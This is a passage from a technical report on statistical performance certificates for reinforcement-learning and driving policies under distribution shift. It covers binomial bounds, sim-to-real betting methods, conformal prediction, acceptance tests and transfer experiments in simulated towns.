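The penalty λ prevents the result from becoming too different. The autoencoder turns the new numbers back into an environment, such as a mug with a narrower opening, and the algorithm adds it to the training set. It then retrains the policy on the larger set, updates the networks and repeats the search.

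Ren and Majumdar tested DRAGEN on grasping and on controlling a pendulum from camera images with changing backgrounds. The policies for both tasks generalised well to simulated environments outside the training distribution. On a physical robot arm, DRAGEN's policies grasped objects more successfully than policies trained by domain randomisation, a common technique that randomly varies preselected properties of the simulation.

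The DRAGEN paper also proves a worst-case bound for the Wasserstein ball, but the bound applies to the predicted cost. Certifying the true cost would also require a limit on the prediction error throughout the ball, including for environments that nobody has simulated. Policies trained with DRAGEN therefore need a separate certificate.

The generated environments cannot be used as the sample for that certificate because the algorithm selects them for difficulty, so they are not independent draws from the deployment distribution.

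## Guarantees that use trials in the deployment environment

A certificate based on trials in the city needs no assumption about how the city differs from the countryside, because the trials come from the distribution that the certificate has to cover. But these trials cost far more than simulation, and an untested policy on public roads can injure people, so developers run few of them.

### Sixty city routes and three hundred rural ones

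Suppose the car drives 60 city routes, drawn independently at random from the routes it will later serve, and completes them all. The Clopper-Pearson calculation used for the rural routes gives

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.0487,

so the failure rate in the city is at most about 4.9%, with 95% confidence. The 300 clean rural routes limit the rural failure rate to 0.99%. To reach the city, we have to add the total variation distance d between the two distributions of routes. The rural record therefore gives the better bound only if

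0.0099 + d < 0.0487,

which means that d must be below about 0.039. Even an unlimited number of clean rural routes would raise this threshold only to 0.049. At the distance of 0.2 between the quiet and busy mixes, the rural record allows a city failure rate of 21%, and 13 clean city routes already improve on that.

Showing that a distance is below 0.039 is also hard. If the two places differ only in their proportions of quiet and busy roads, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 7,500 observed routes in each place to bring the total error below 0.04 with 99% confidence. A developer who can observe that many routes in the city would probably do better to test the car there.

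In the calculation for the city, a route has to count as a failure if a safety driver takes over, since nobody knows how it would have ended. One failure in 60 routes raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 7.7%. The developer also has to fix the number of routes in advance or use a method that permits early stopping.

A good policy can fail such a test by bad luck. If the operator requires a proven failure rate below 5%, a policy that fails on 1% of city routes has only a 55% chance of completing 60 in a row. With 93 routes, the test can allow one failure, and the chance of passing rises to 76%. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this probability the availability of a certificate. The paper studies classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough, but the binomial arithmetic is the same. For an error limit of 10% and 50 groups that each need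 a certificate, it calculates that an 80% chance of passing requires 450 examples per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. A policy that only just meets its requirement therefore needs many more trials to certify.

### Supplementing real drives with simulated ones

Running 10,000 city routes in a simulator can cost less than running a few real ones, but a bound computed from the simulated routes applies only to the simulated city. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) compares two earlier ways to extend such a bound to the real city.

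Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) assume a limit on how much worse the robot can do in reality than in simulation. If the simulated car completes all 10,000 routes and the assumed gap is three percentage points, the certified failure rate is about 3%. The certificate is false if the real gap is six points, but assuming a larger gap to be cautious raises the certified rate by the same amount. Real drives are little help in checking the assumption, because confirming a total failure rate of 3% takes 99 city routes without a failure, and those would certify the same 3% without a simulator. The method is useful when the limit comes from another source, such as physical measurements.

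SureSim, by Badithela and colleagues, estimates the gap from paired trials, in which the robot attempts the same task from the same starting point in simulation and in reality. It builds on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that corrects many cheap predictions with a few true outcomes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average over many simulated trials + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs.

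Suppose the simulated car completes 92% of 10,000 routes. In 100 paired trials, the real car fails on two routes that the simulated car completes, and the two cars have the same result on the other 98. The estimated success rate in the city is then 92% − 2% = 90%. The differences within pairs vary much less than the outcomes, so the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 100 real routes alone. Without the simulator, the developer would need roughly 450 real routes for the same precision.

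This advantage disappears for a policy that almost never fails. If 60 pairs all end in success, the upper bound on the probability that the real car fails where the simulated one succeeds is 4.9%, which is the same bound that the 60 real drives give without the simulation.

The two methods also work best with different simulators. Chen and Weng point out that the ideal simulator for the first has a gap exactly equal to the assumed one, while the ideal simulator for SureSim is wrong by the same amount, however large, in every trial. Neither description helps an engineer much in building a simulator. Pairing is also impractical on a public road, because a simulated copy of a drive would have to reproduce every pedestrian and every other driver. A later method, X4Val, replaces the pairs with a learned prediction for each real trial, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of a large sample.

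### Betting on the next drive

Chen and Weng use simulators without assuming anything about their accuracy. Their method tests every possible value of the true average with a series of imaginary bets. For each candidate value μ, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that μ is the true average. Before each real trial, the gambler chooses a stake λ. When the result y arrives, a number between 0 and 1, the wealth changes to

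new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(y − μ)).

If μ is the true average, y − μ averages zero, so no way of choosing λ beforehand gives the gambler an advantage. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, then implies that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method rules out every candidate whose wealth has reached 20, and the remaining candidates form the certificate. The true average has at least a 95% chance of staying in the certificate throughout the test, so the developer can look at the results after every drive and stop at any time.

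The largest stake that cannot make the wealth negative is 1/μ. With this stake, each success multiplies the wealth by 1/μ, so after the 60 clean city routes it exceeds 20 for every μ below 0.951. This certifies a failure rate of at most 4.9%, the same as before. But a failure on the first route would have reduced the wealth to zero for every candidate μ, and no later success could have restored it. With half the stake, a failure would only halve the wealth, but the 60 clean routes would certify a failure rate of at most 9.3%.

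The simulators help to choose the stake. Each simulator in a "bank" supplies an average result and a variance. The method weights them by how well they have predicted the real results so far, and combines them into a predicted average m and variance v. The stake is

λ = κ(m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²),

where κ, at most 1, makes the betting more cautious. The method also limits the stake to keep the wealth positive. The formula approximates the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.

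Suppose the simulators predict a success rate of 0.9, the candidate rate is 0.8 and κ is 0.5. The variance is 0.09, so λ is 0.5. Each success raises the wealth by 10% and each failure lowers it by 40%. After 90 real routes with nine failures, the wealth is 1.1⁸¹ × 0.6⁹ ≈ 23, which rules out 0.8. If the simulators had predicted 0.7, the gambler would have bet on failures and lost money, at least until the weights shifted to better simulators. The certificate would then have been wider but still valid, because inaccurate predictions cannot give the gambler an advantage when the candidate is the true success rate.

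Chen and Weng also bound how far the wealth can fall behind that of a gambler who knows the true average and variance. The bound depends on the error of the best simulator in the bank and on a penalty for having to find that simulator. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of simulators, so increasing a bank from 7 to 756 simulators multiplies it by 3.4. A developer who knows little about the city should therefore include many varied simulators. A second theorem gives a tighter bound if one simulator is accurate and clearly better than the others.

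The tests used artificial distributions and results from three physical robots: a humanoid following joystick commands, a mobile robot arm locating a target, and a four-legged robot recovering from being hit by a pendulum. Averaged over nine baselines, the certificates were 51.6% narrower (± 16%). With at most 30 real trials, the reduction was 32.26% (± 8%), and with at most ten it was 10%. Because these are averages over several baselines, the gain over the best of them is smaller. In one comparison with a deliberately biased bank, the average reduction was 22.9% (± 60%), so a poor bank can also make the certificate wider.

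For the robot arm and the four-legged robot, the bank consisted of artificial distributions rather than simulations of the robots. The method can therefore help even without a physical simulator, but these experiments don't show how much a realistic simulator would add. On the humanoid task, three variants of a physics simulation roughly matched the performance of much larger artificial banks.

If a car completes 60 test routes without a failure, no betting strategy can lower the 95% confidence bound on its failure rate below 4.9%, because a car with a failure rate just under 4.9% has more than a 5% chance of completing all 60. Simulators can lower this bound only if the developer assumes something about their accuracy. Betting strategies can give narrower intervals when the tests include some failures or produce graded results such as tracking errors.

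### Conformal prediction and a bounded shift

Some operators need a bound on the return of the next drive rather than on the average return. Conformal prediction provides one by ranking the returns. If the 60 city routes and the next one come from the same distribution, the next return is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls below the sixth-lowest of the 60 returns with a probability of at most 6/61, or just under 10%. The next return is at least as high as the lowest of the 60 with a probability of at least 60/61, or about 98.4%, so 60 routes are too few for a 99% bound.

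These probabilities average over all the samples that the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky sample gives a bound that fails more often. To guard against this, the developer can require the guarantee to hold for at least 95% of possible samples. This raises the required probability by √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)). For n = 200, the increase is 8.7 percentage points, so a 90% guarantee must use the third-lowest return as its bound instead of the twentieth-lowest. For n = 60, the increase is 15.8 points, and this method cannot provide a 90% guarantee.

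When the deployment distribution differs from the trial distribution by a bounded amount, the guarantee needs a further allowance. If the total variation distance between rural and city routes is at most 0.05, the probability of a return below any given level can rise by at most five percentage points. A 90% guarantee in the city therefore requires a bound that holds for 95% of rural routes, which is the fifteenth-lowest of 300 rural returns instead of the thirtieth-lowest. If the distance is 0.1 or more, no 90% guarantee is possible. Alternatively, if moving to the city lowers each drive's return by at most M, subtracting M from the rural bound gives a valid bound for the city, even if every drive changes.

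*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaknesses of two adjustments that do not rely on an assumed distance. Reweighting the data requires estimating probability ratios, and errors in those estimates can reduce coverage. Adaptive methods change the bound as errors occur, but generally don't provide a probabilistic guarantee for control.

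### Shifts caused by a change of policy

A new policy can change the distribution even if the city stays the same, because it takes the car into different situations. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues study this problem for controllers that rely on an imperfect model of the system. A function h measures safety and is positive in every safe state. The controller chooses actions that keep h from falling too quickly, even if the model is wrong by a margin r, so h never becomes negative. Conformal prediction can be used to calculate r from model errors recorded in earlier runs. But a controller that uses this margin acts differently from the one that produced the recordings, so it may encounter larger errors.

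A difference between the calibration policy and the deployed controller can be disastrous, as a constructed example shows. A state x is safe as long as it is not negative. According to the model, a positive control input raises x, but in reality it lowers x. The calibration policy always applies an input of −0.3, which raises x, so every calibration run is safe. The model error stays below 1.34 in 90% of these runs. A controller that uses 1.34 as its safety margin applies a large positive input to keep x away from zero, which drives x below zero in every run. The error also exceeds 1.34 every time, so the coverage drops from 90% to 0%. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but the danger was not visible in the calibration data.

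Their method changes the policy in stages and collects new runs after each change. If q is the conformal bound from the latest runs, the next margin has to satisfy

new margin ≥ q + κ · |new margin − old margin|,

where κ now limits how much the model error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. With an old margin of 2, q = 1.5 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid new margin is 1.62. Reducing it straight to 1.5 would ignore the effect of the new policy.

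In a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, the method covered the model error in 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. Calibrating once and keeping the margin covered it in only 66.8% of runs, and recalibrating without the allowance covered it in 87.2%. No collisions occurred with any of the three, even in runs where the model error exceeded its bound. The guarantee depends on a valid κ, and the constant that the theory provides grows exponentially with the length of a run.

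The car's 60 clean city routes certify only the policy that drove them. If the developer retrains that policy on those drives, the new policy needs a new test or a proven limit on how much retraining can affect performance.

### An acceptance test for a purchased policy

A company that buys a policy may be able to send it observations and receive actions, but not to inspect its network or training. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for this situation. An episode counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a limit on unsafe behaviour. Combining the two prevents a policy from appearing safe because its episodes end early. The test runs 10,000 episodes for each of nine combinations of observation noise and action noise. The policy passes a combination if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. All nine bounds hold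 simultaneously with 90% confidence.

The table shows the upper bounds without noise for policies from four training methods on three simulated robots. The methods are PPO and TRPO, which are standard algorithms, and their Lagrangian versions, which penalise unsafe behaviour during training.

| Training method | Ant | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81.8% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
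| TRPO | 99.9% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.0% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Only two of the 12 policies passed. The TRPO policy for the ant missed its goal in 1.5% of episodes but broke the safety limit in 99.8%, so a buyer who looked only at task completion would have accepted it. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the car failed in 4.6% of episodes and narrowly failed to meet the limit. It would have met the limit without the correction for nine combinations, since a 90% bound for this combination alone would have been about 4.9%.

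Noise in the actions hardly affected the point robot's TRPO-Lagrangian policy, which still passed at the highest noise level tested. With the same level of noise in its observations as well, the policy failed in 68% of episodes.

The test also calculates a lower bound on the average reward, but this bound was too low to be useful in practice. In one case, the PPO policy for the point robot earned 26.45 on average, but its guaranteed average was −273.54. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, and a deduction of 300 after 10,000 episodes implies that they assumed a range of possible returns of about 20,000. If the returns varied little, an empirical Bernstein bound would reduce the deduction to about 25, which would still cancel nearly all of the reward. A narrower range would help more, if the buyer could justify it.

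All of these results come from simulation, with one trained policy for each algorithm and robot. Most developers could not run 10,000 episodes per condition on real roads. Even a policy that never failed would need 88 drives in each of nine conditions, 792 in total, to pass with the same limit and confidence.

### Deploy, reject or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a trained policy may control an industrial process. Besides deploying or rejecting the policy, the system can abstain in doubtful cases, and a conventional controller then runs the process. The operator first declares a distribution of working conditions, such as sensor noise, delays and drift. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions drawn from this distribution.

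The system searches a simulator for conditions near the boundary between success and failure, concentrating on those likely under the declared distribution. A neural network uses the results to estimate the risk p that the policy is unsafe. To correct for errors in p, the system compares the network's estimates with the true labels of 500 other policies. Each unsafe policy gets a score of 1 − p, using its own p, and each safe one gets 0. The correction q is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. The system deploys the new policy if p + q is at most 0.05, rejects it if p alone is above 0.05, and otherwise abstains.

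The ranking argument of conformal prediction shows that the probability that a new policy is both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%. This probability is an average over policies from the same source as the 500. The probability that a deployed policy is unsafe can be higher. If the system deployed only 20% of policies, up to half of those could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. If 8% of all policies were unsafe, the system could deploy every policy and still satisfy the guarantee.

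The correction also blocks every deployment if q exceeds 0.05. Otherwise, the decision depends mostly on the network. An unsafe policy scores more than 0.05 unless the network estimated its risk at 0.95 or higher, so q exceeds 0.05 if more than about 10% of the 500 policies are unsafe and have estimates below 0.95.

Jang and colleagues tested the system on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. The system reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies, and 4.4% of the policies it deployed were unsafe. The best competing method decided 79.8% of cases, and 8.6% of the policies it deployed were unsafe. When the system could not abstain, its unsafe share rose to 16.4%.

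The guarantee assumes that the declared distribution is the true one. A 10% mismatch raised the share of unsafe deployments from 4.4% to 7.2%. A 30% mismatch raised it to 19.4%, or to 9.2% if the system kept recalibrating on recent data. The 500 policies also came from 18 training configurations with different random seeds, so a policy from another company would not come from the same population. Jang and colleagues recommend that operators check the simulator against the plant and first run the system in shadow mode, where it makes decisions without controlling anything.

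### Noticing that a certificate has lapsed

City traffic changes after the test, and the certificate doesn't show when its conditions no longer hold. If the operator notices the change, reweighting the earlier results can sometimes update the certificate without new trials. If the share of busy roads rises from 10% to 30%, as in the earlier example, each result from a busy road gets a weight of 3 and each result from a quiet one a weight of 0.78. The reweighted estimate from 300 earlier routes is only about as precise as an estimate from 208 routes driven in the new traffic.

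Priye and colleagues tested reweighting on a classifier that sorts customer requests and answers only when it is confident. They required at least 90% of its answers to be correct. When the share of requests outside its subject area rose to 30%, only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Reweighting with the exact proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answered 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of its answers were correct, below the requirement.

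They then left the requests unchanged and turned some of the confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting cannot correct for this change because the inputs have the same distribution as before, so every weight is 1. When they turned 5% of those answers into errors, recalibrating on newly labelled data restored the precision to 91.3%, but the classifier answered only about half of all requests. At 10%, no certificate was possible. For the car, the equivalent would be city drivers starting to cut in more often on roads that otherwise look the same.

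Their monitor was also slow. It checked the results repeatedly, with a correction to limit false alarms, and detected a 2.5% change of this second kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. These experiments used text classifiers, but a monitor for a robot has the same problem because rare failures provide little information.

An alarm based on failures would be slow for the car. Suppose the certificate limits the failure rate to 1%, and a gambler bets on every drive that the true rate is higher. If the alarm sounds when the gambler's money reaches 20 times the starting amount, the chance of it ever sounding falsely is at most 5%. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the alarm takes about 73 drives to sound even with the best stake, and the car will have failed three or four times by then. If the rate has risen to 2%, it takes about 765 drives and 15 failures.

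Monitoring the observations can give a warning before the first failure. Suppose a program scores each route by how unusual its camera images are, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds those of all 300 rural routes. By the ranking argument, the probability of a false alarm on a new rural route is at most 1/301. This limits false alarms but not missed changes. If the score depends mainly on brightness, the program may flag every street at night, where the car drives well, and overlook a tram in daylight. It would also miss the drivers who cut in more often, at least until they did so in front of the camera.

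Some systems both detect a change in conditions and respond to it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues cite two examples. The method by Huang and colleagues (2024) switches between policies when it detects a shift, and the one by Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2025) combines detecting unfamiliar conditions with a safe fallback controller. The fallback needs its own guarantee in the conditions that trigger it, because a car that stops whenever its images look unfamiliar could stop on tram tracks.

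## Experiments on policies moved to new roads and changed environments

A policy may perform much better than its certificate guarantees, so researchers measure its actual performance by training it in one environment and running it in another. Many driving experiments use the simulated towns in CARLA.

### Imitation policies on hills and roundabouts

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARNOVEL, an early benchmark for such moves. Two leading methods of the time had succeeded on almost every route in CARLA's standard challenge after training in Town01 and moving to Town02. Filos and colleagues also trained in Town01, but tested on routes with hills, roundabouts and turns that are not right angles, none of which appeared in training. All the policies learned by imitating recordings of CARLA's built-in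 autopilot. The table shows how often they reached the destination without breaking a rule or crashing, in ten runs per route.

| Method | Unusual turns (7 routes) | Hills (4 routes) | Roundabouts (5 routes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Learning by cheating, camera | 0% | 50% | 8% |
| Learning by cheating, exact scene data | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Deep imitative model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
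| Robust imitative planning, average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Robust imitative planning, worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The policy in the third row received the simulator's record of the scene instead of camera images and still failed almost everywhere. Its failures did not come from poor perception, so a certificate for changed observations would not have covered them.

Filos and colleagues proposed robust imitative planning, which trains several networks on the same recordings. Each network scores possible paths by how likely the autopilot would be to take them, and the worst-case version of the method chooses the path whose lowest score is highest. This resembles robust training, with a set of networks in place of a set of environments, but it guarantees nothing about a new road because the networks may all be wrong in the same way. Still, disagreement between the networks was a useful warning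 four seconds before a crash. In a variant, the autopilot provides a demonstration when the networks disagree, and the success rate rose with more demonstrations.

The ten runs per route add less information than fully independent runs would. Conditional imitation learning completed 20% of the roundabout runs with a reported standard error of zero, as would happen if it always completed the same one of the five routes and never the other four. If each route counts as only one sample, even a policy that completed all five could fail on up to 45% of similar routes, at 95% confidence.

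### Reinforcement learning in unseen towns

Results on how well policies transfer differ sharply across more recent reinforcement learning studies. The policy in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained in Town10HD, in dense fog and in heavy rain at night. Its success rate was 91.2% there, 100% in Town05 without further training, and 85.0% in Town02 after adapting to that town.

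The slides don't give the number of test episodes, which matters because 20 successes in 20 episodes would show only that the success rate is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. In Town10HD, 8.8% of episodes failed even though the rates of collisions, off-road driving and timeouts were all 0.000 per kilometre, so the cause of these failures is unclear. In Town05, the policy covered 94.6% of the route on average, so an episode could apparently count as a success before the car reached the end.

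*InDRiVE* (2025) uses curiosity-driven exploration to learn a model of the environment. Its policies trained in Town01, where they succeeded in 66% to 96% of episodes, depending on the task. In Town02 they succeeded in 83% to 100%. An episode counted as a success if the policy avoided collisions and lane departures, which is easier than reaching a destination. The imitation policies also handled the move from Town01 to Town02 almost perfectly but then failed at roundabouts, so this move is a weak test of how a policy copes with new roads.

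*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports much worse results. Its policy is trained with the help of a vision-language model, which relates images to text. After training in Town 2, the policy had an average success rate of 5.8% over Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5. Two competing methods, VLM-RL and ChatScene-PPO, reached 6.8% and 14.3%. These low rates fit the heavy losses that Wibowo and colleagues found when they moved highway policies to other road layouts.

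The ranking changes when the policies are compared by collision speed. The average in the unseen towns was 4.9 km/h for DriveVLM-RL and about 11 km/h for the other two. ChatScene-PPO would score best under a reward that counts only completed routes, while DriveVLM-RL could score best under one that mainly penalises violent impacts. A certificate of performance under one of these rewards would therefore provide little information about performance under the other.

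Two policies from the same training method can also differ greatly in a new place. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) describes a battery-powered racing car trained by reinforcement learning on one track and then tested for 20 laps on another. Its three policies differed only in their random starting weights. One beat the baseline's best and average lap times after a single collision, but the other two left the track so often that the team had to stop the runs. A good result for one policy would therefore have been poor evidence that another would drive well. Training on the new track for one more battery charge made the laps faster and more consistent.

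### The number of training maps

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) varies the number of training scenarios from 10 to 50,000. Each scenario is a road map with the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. The policies learn by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of a policy drive in the same traffic. The table shows how often the car caused a collision.

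| Training and test traffic | 10 scenarios | 50,000 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only, tested in self-play traffic | 14% | 0.5–1% |
| Self-play only, tested among recorded human drivers | 25.2% | 2% |
| Self-play with human data, tested among recorded human drivers | 14% | 0.7% |

The human data consisted of 30 minutes of driving. A second policy learned to imitate it, and training kept the self-play policy close to the imitation policy. More maps helped in every case but did not fully make up for unfamiliar drivers. With 50,000 maps and no human data, the policy still caused at least twice as many collisions among human drivers as in self-play traffic.

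More scenarios also make a certificate possible. With ten training environments, the PAC-Bayes bound at 99% confidence is at least 57 percentage points above the failure rate measured in those environments, even if training does not move the policy away from the prior. With 50,000, this minimum gap falls to one percentage point. The bound would cover new scenarios from the same source, which may not include the city where the car will drive. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) studies how to train a policy for a particular city using the city's map but no recordings of its human drivers.

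A test on new maps is informative only if the maps were not used in training. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained policies in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates traffic scenarios from numbered seeds. It used three or five seeds for training and reserved seeds 10,000 to 10,019 for the test. MetaDrive divides the seed by the number of available scenarios, which is 100 by default, and uses the remainder as the scenario number. The test seeds therefore became scenarios 0 to 19, which were part of the training set. The team noticed the problem because the new method and the baseline both had catastrophes in about 40% of episodes.

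They raised the number of scenarios to 10,000 and reported the new results. But by the rule they state, the test still uses scenarios 0 to 19, since 10,000 divided by 10,000 also has a remainder of 0. The training seeds they list (42, 123, 456, 789 and 2024) do not lead to these scenarios under either setting, so their explanation seems incomplete. Comparing the generated maps would show whether the scenarios overlap. An overlap would invalidate a certificate, because the developer would have chosen the policy on the same scenarios used to test it.

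### Different drivers at the same junction

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving with Latent State Inference and Spatial-Temporal Relationships*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) changed the drivers but kept the road the same. The task was to turn right at a T-junction without traffic lights. In training, each surrounding driver had a 50% chance of being aggressive and refusing to yield. The best policy succeeded in about 30% of episodes, and most of its failures were harmless because the car just waited without finding a gap.

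In the test, Ma and colleagues varied the proportion of aggressive drivers. The policy's lead over the other methods grew as the traffic became more aggressive. However, they reported each success rate relative to the average of all methods, so readers cannot tell how far any policy's success rate fell.

A total variation bound would be useless here. If the proportion of considerate drivers falls from 50% to 30%, the distance is 0.2 for a single driver and 0.48 for a scene with ten independently chosen drivers. The latter is larger than the policy's success rate.

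### Small losses on driving images

Some changes of location cause only a small loss in accuracy. *BDD100K* (2018) is a collection of 100,000 driving videos from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other regions, recorded in varied weather and at different times of day. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice, includes a test of image classification on this collection. Accuracy was 87.9% on images from the training locations and 86.9% on images from other locations.

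The classifiers in this test labelled separate images and did not drive, so their errors could not accumulate. The small loss suggests that street scenes in different places are fairly similar for the purpose of classification, but it does not imply that a policy would drive equally well in those places.

An average can also hide a large drop in accuracy in one region. WILDS reports that average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.0% on satellite images from later years than the training images, while accuracy in Africa fell from 69.1% to 32.3%.

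The later images might have been harder to classify. To check this, WILDS trained a second model on the same number of images, half of them from the later period. Its accuracy on the later images was 57.4% on average and 48.6% in the worst region, compared with 53.0% and 32.3% for the first model. Much of the first model's drop in accuracy therefore came from its unfamiliarity with the later images. For driving, the equivalent check is to train a second policy in the test town. Without it, a higher success rate in an unseen town, as in Town05, may only mean that the town is easier.

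### Training without noise for a noisy game

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found that agents sometimes do better in a noisy environment if they trained in a quiet one than if they trained in the noisy one. They named the effect after tennis players who practise indoors before an outdoor match.

Bono and colleagues built versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout small enough to list every state. They then added random noise to the transition probabilities, so that the game occasionally jumped to a state that its rules did not allow. With changes to the layouts and opponents, this gave 60 environments. One group of agents trained in the altered game and another in the original, and both groups then played the altered game. The results were averaged over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes. In many comparisons, the agents trained in the original game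 earned more reward. The same happened when the alteration was a meaningful change, such as letting ghosts teleport, instead of random noise.

Both groups earned less when the noise was stronger. The best policy for the noisy game earns at least as much there as any policy from the quiet game, so a quiet environment is not better preparation in principle. The agents that trained with noise had failed to find that best policy. The effect concerns how easily an agent learns, whereas a certificate applies to the finished policy, wherever it was trained.

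Exploration may explain part of the effect. Agents trained in the noisy game did better than those trained in the quiet game when the two groups had tried different state-action pairs, and worse when they had tried mostly the same ones. Bono and colleagues report that this difference in exploration correlates with the lead of the agents trained in the quiet game, at 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong. These positive correlations conflict with the first finding, so the sign or the definition of the lead may be a misprint.

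Because the size of the noise is known, one can estimate what a distance bound would guarantee. If negative probabilities count as zero, the weaker noise sends about 4% of the probability to arbitrary states at every step. The chance of 50 steps without such a jump is then about one in seven. A bound that assumes the worst outcome after every jump would therefore guarantee very little, even though many of the jumps probably do no harm.

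Training with noise can also improve performance in an environment without noise. In the running-robot results that Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed, a policy trained with noisy rewards scored 6,812 in a test without noise, while one trained on exact rewards scored 5,751. Bono and colleagues mainly used simple learning algorithms that store a value for every state and action, and they leave open whether the effect they report extends to deep reinforcement learning and physical environments.

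### Whether robustness to one change carries over

Wibowo and colleagues compared published results for a simulated robot hand under three changes. If robustness to one change carried over to others, a developer could test a policy against a few convenient changes and trust it with the rest. The table shows roughly what share of its training success rate each method lost under the harder version of each change.

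| Method | New colours and textures | Moving background and lights | New camera position |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 30% | 35% | 81% |
| SRM | 45% | 49% | 81% |
| SVEA | 55% | 61% | 81% |
| SGQN | 64% | 64% | 43% |
| VRL3 | 100% | 99% | 76% |

The methods rank almost identically in the first two columns and almost in reverse in the third. Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy, however, places the three changes in different parts of the environment: starting states, dynamics and observations. The first two changes both affect the scene's colour and lighting, while a new camera position moves everything in the image. With only five methods, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that robustness to one change carries over to another when both alter the policy's input images in similar ways, even if they belong to different parts of the environment.

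In CARLA, robustness to mild changes in weather and lighting was a poor guide to robustness on new roads. SVEA earned 8% more reward than in training under mild changes, but 76% less under severe ones and 96% less on new road layouts. SRM lost 3%, 51% and 86% in the same conditions. The ranking of the seven methods was more stable than the size of their losses. DrQ lost the least and CURL the most both in severe weather and on new layouts, and the rank correlation between those two conditions was 0.79 across all seven methods. A weather test could therefore have helped to choose among these methods, but it would not have predicted how much reward the chosen one would lose on new roads.

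The learning algorithm also matters if training continues after the change. Wibowo and colleagues trained three algorithms in a grid world and changed one part of the environment after 250 episodes. DQN recovered best from the change that harmed PPO most, in which the obstacles began to move. When the agent's view shifted by one cell, DQN's performance dropped sharply and PPO's only slightly.

Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on all the methods in RobustRLlib, with five training runs per method and 20 episodes per condition. On their normalised scale, robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest shifts and 5.1 points higher under the strongest.

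Among methods that learn by interacting with the environment, domain randomisation did best under changed dynamics, which it is designed for, and under delays. A method that trains against a learned attacker on the observations did best under observation errors and under action errors. Among methods that learn from fixed recordings, the best one depended on the kind of shift.

Combined shifts reduced performance more than any one of them alone. When Chen and colleagues applied several at once to a hopping robot and to an arm that pushes objects, even the strongest methods fell below half of their normal score. Separate certificates for each shift would not rule out such a drop. For example, a car might cope with either a wet road or images that arrive late, but crash when it faces both.

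In another of their experiments, a robot policy that inserts a battery into a computer mouse kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest blur. A change in brightness had almost no effect, although it altered the images about seven times as much as the blur. A certificate with a perturbation budget based on the size of the change would therefore exclude the harmless brightness change before the harmful blur.

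A policy can also score well while behaving unsafely. Two policies for opening a drawer performed equally well, but one stayed within its joint movement limits in 84% of episodes and the other in none. A certificate for the task reward alone would not have shown this difference.

### Crash records from newly entered cities

Some operators of driverless taxis, such as Waymo, publish the number of crashes and the distance driven in each city they serve. These figures are collected after deployment, so they do not certify performance in advance. They also cover the whole driving system, which includes maps, sensors, safety rules and remote staff as well as the learned policy. The operator may have trained that policy by imitation learning, reinforcement learning or both.

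Serious crashes are rare, so a system's safety record in a new city remains inconclusive for a long time. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a million kilometres without an injury crash shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about three per million kilometres. If the system has 0.5 injury crashes per million kilometres in its first city, it would have to drive about six million kilometres in the second city without an injury crash to show, with the same confidence, that its rate there is no higher.

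Comparing crash rates between cities has further problems. Operators choose the streets, hours and weather in which their cars drive, and often start with a small area. A steady crash rate may mean that the system copes well with the new city, or that the operator began with its easier parts. Operators also update their software, so a record over several months may combine several policies. Other drivers cause some of the crashes, and their behaviour differs between cities.

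### Certificates and results on a second kind of road

No published study appears to have computed a performance certificate for a driving policy on one kind of road and then checked it on another. CROP changed the measured positions and speeds of vehicles in its highway task but kept the same kind of road. The PAC-Bayes drone trials moved policies from simulated obstacle courses to physical ones.

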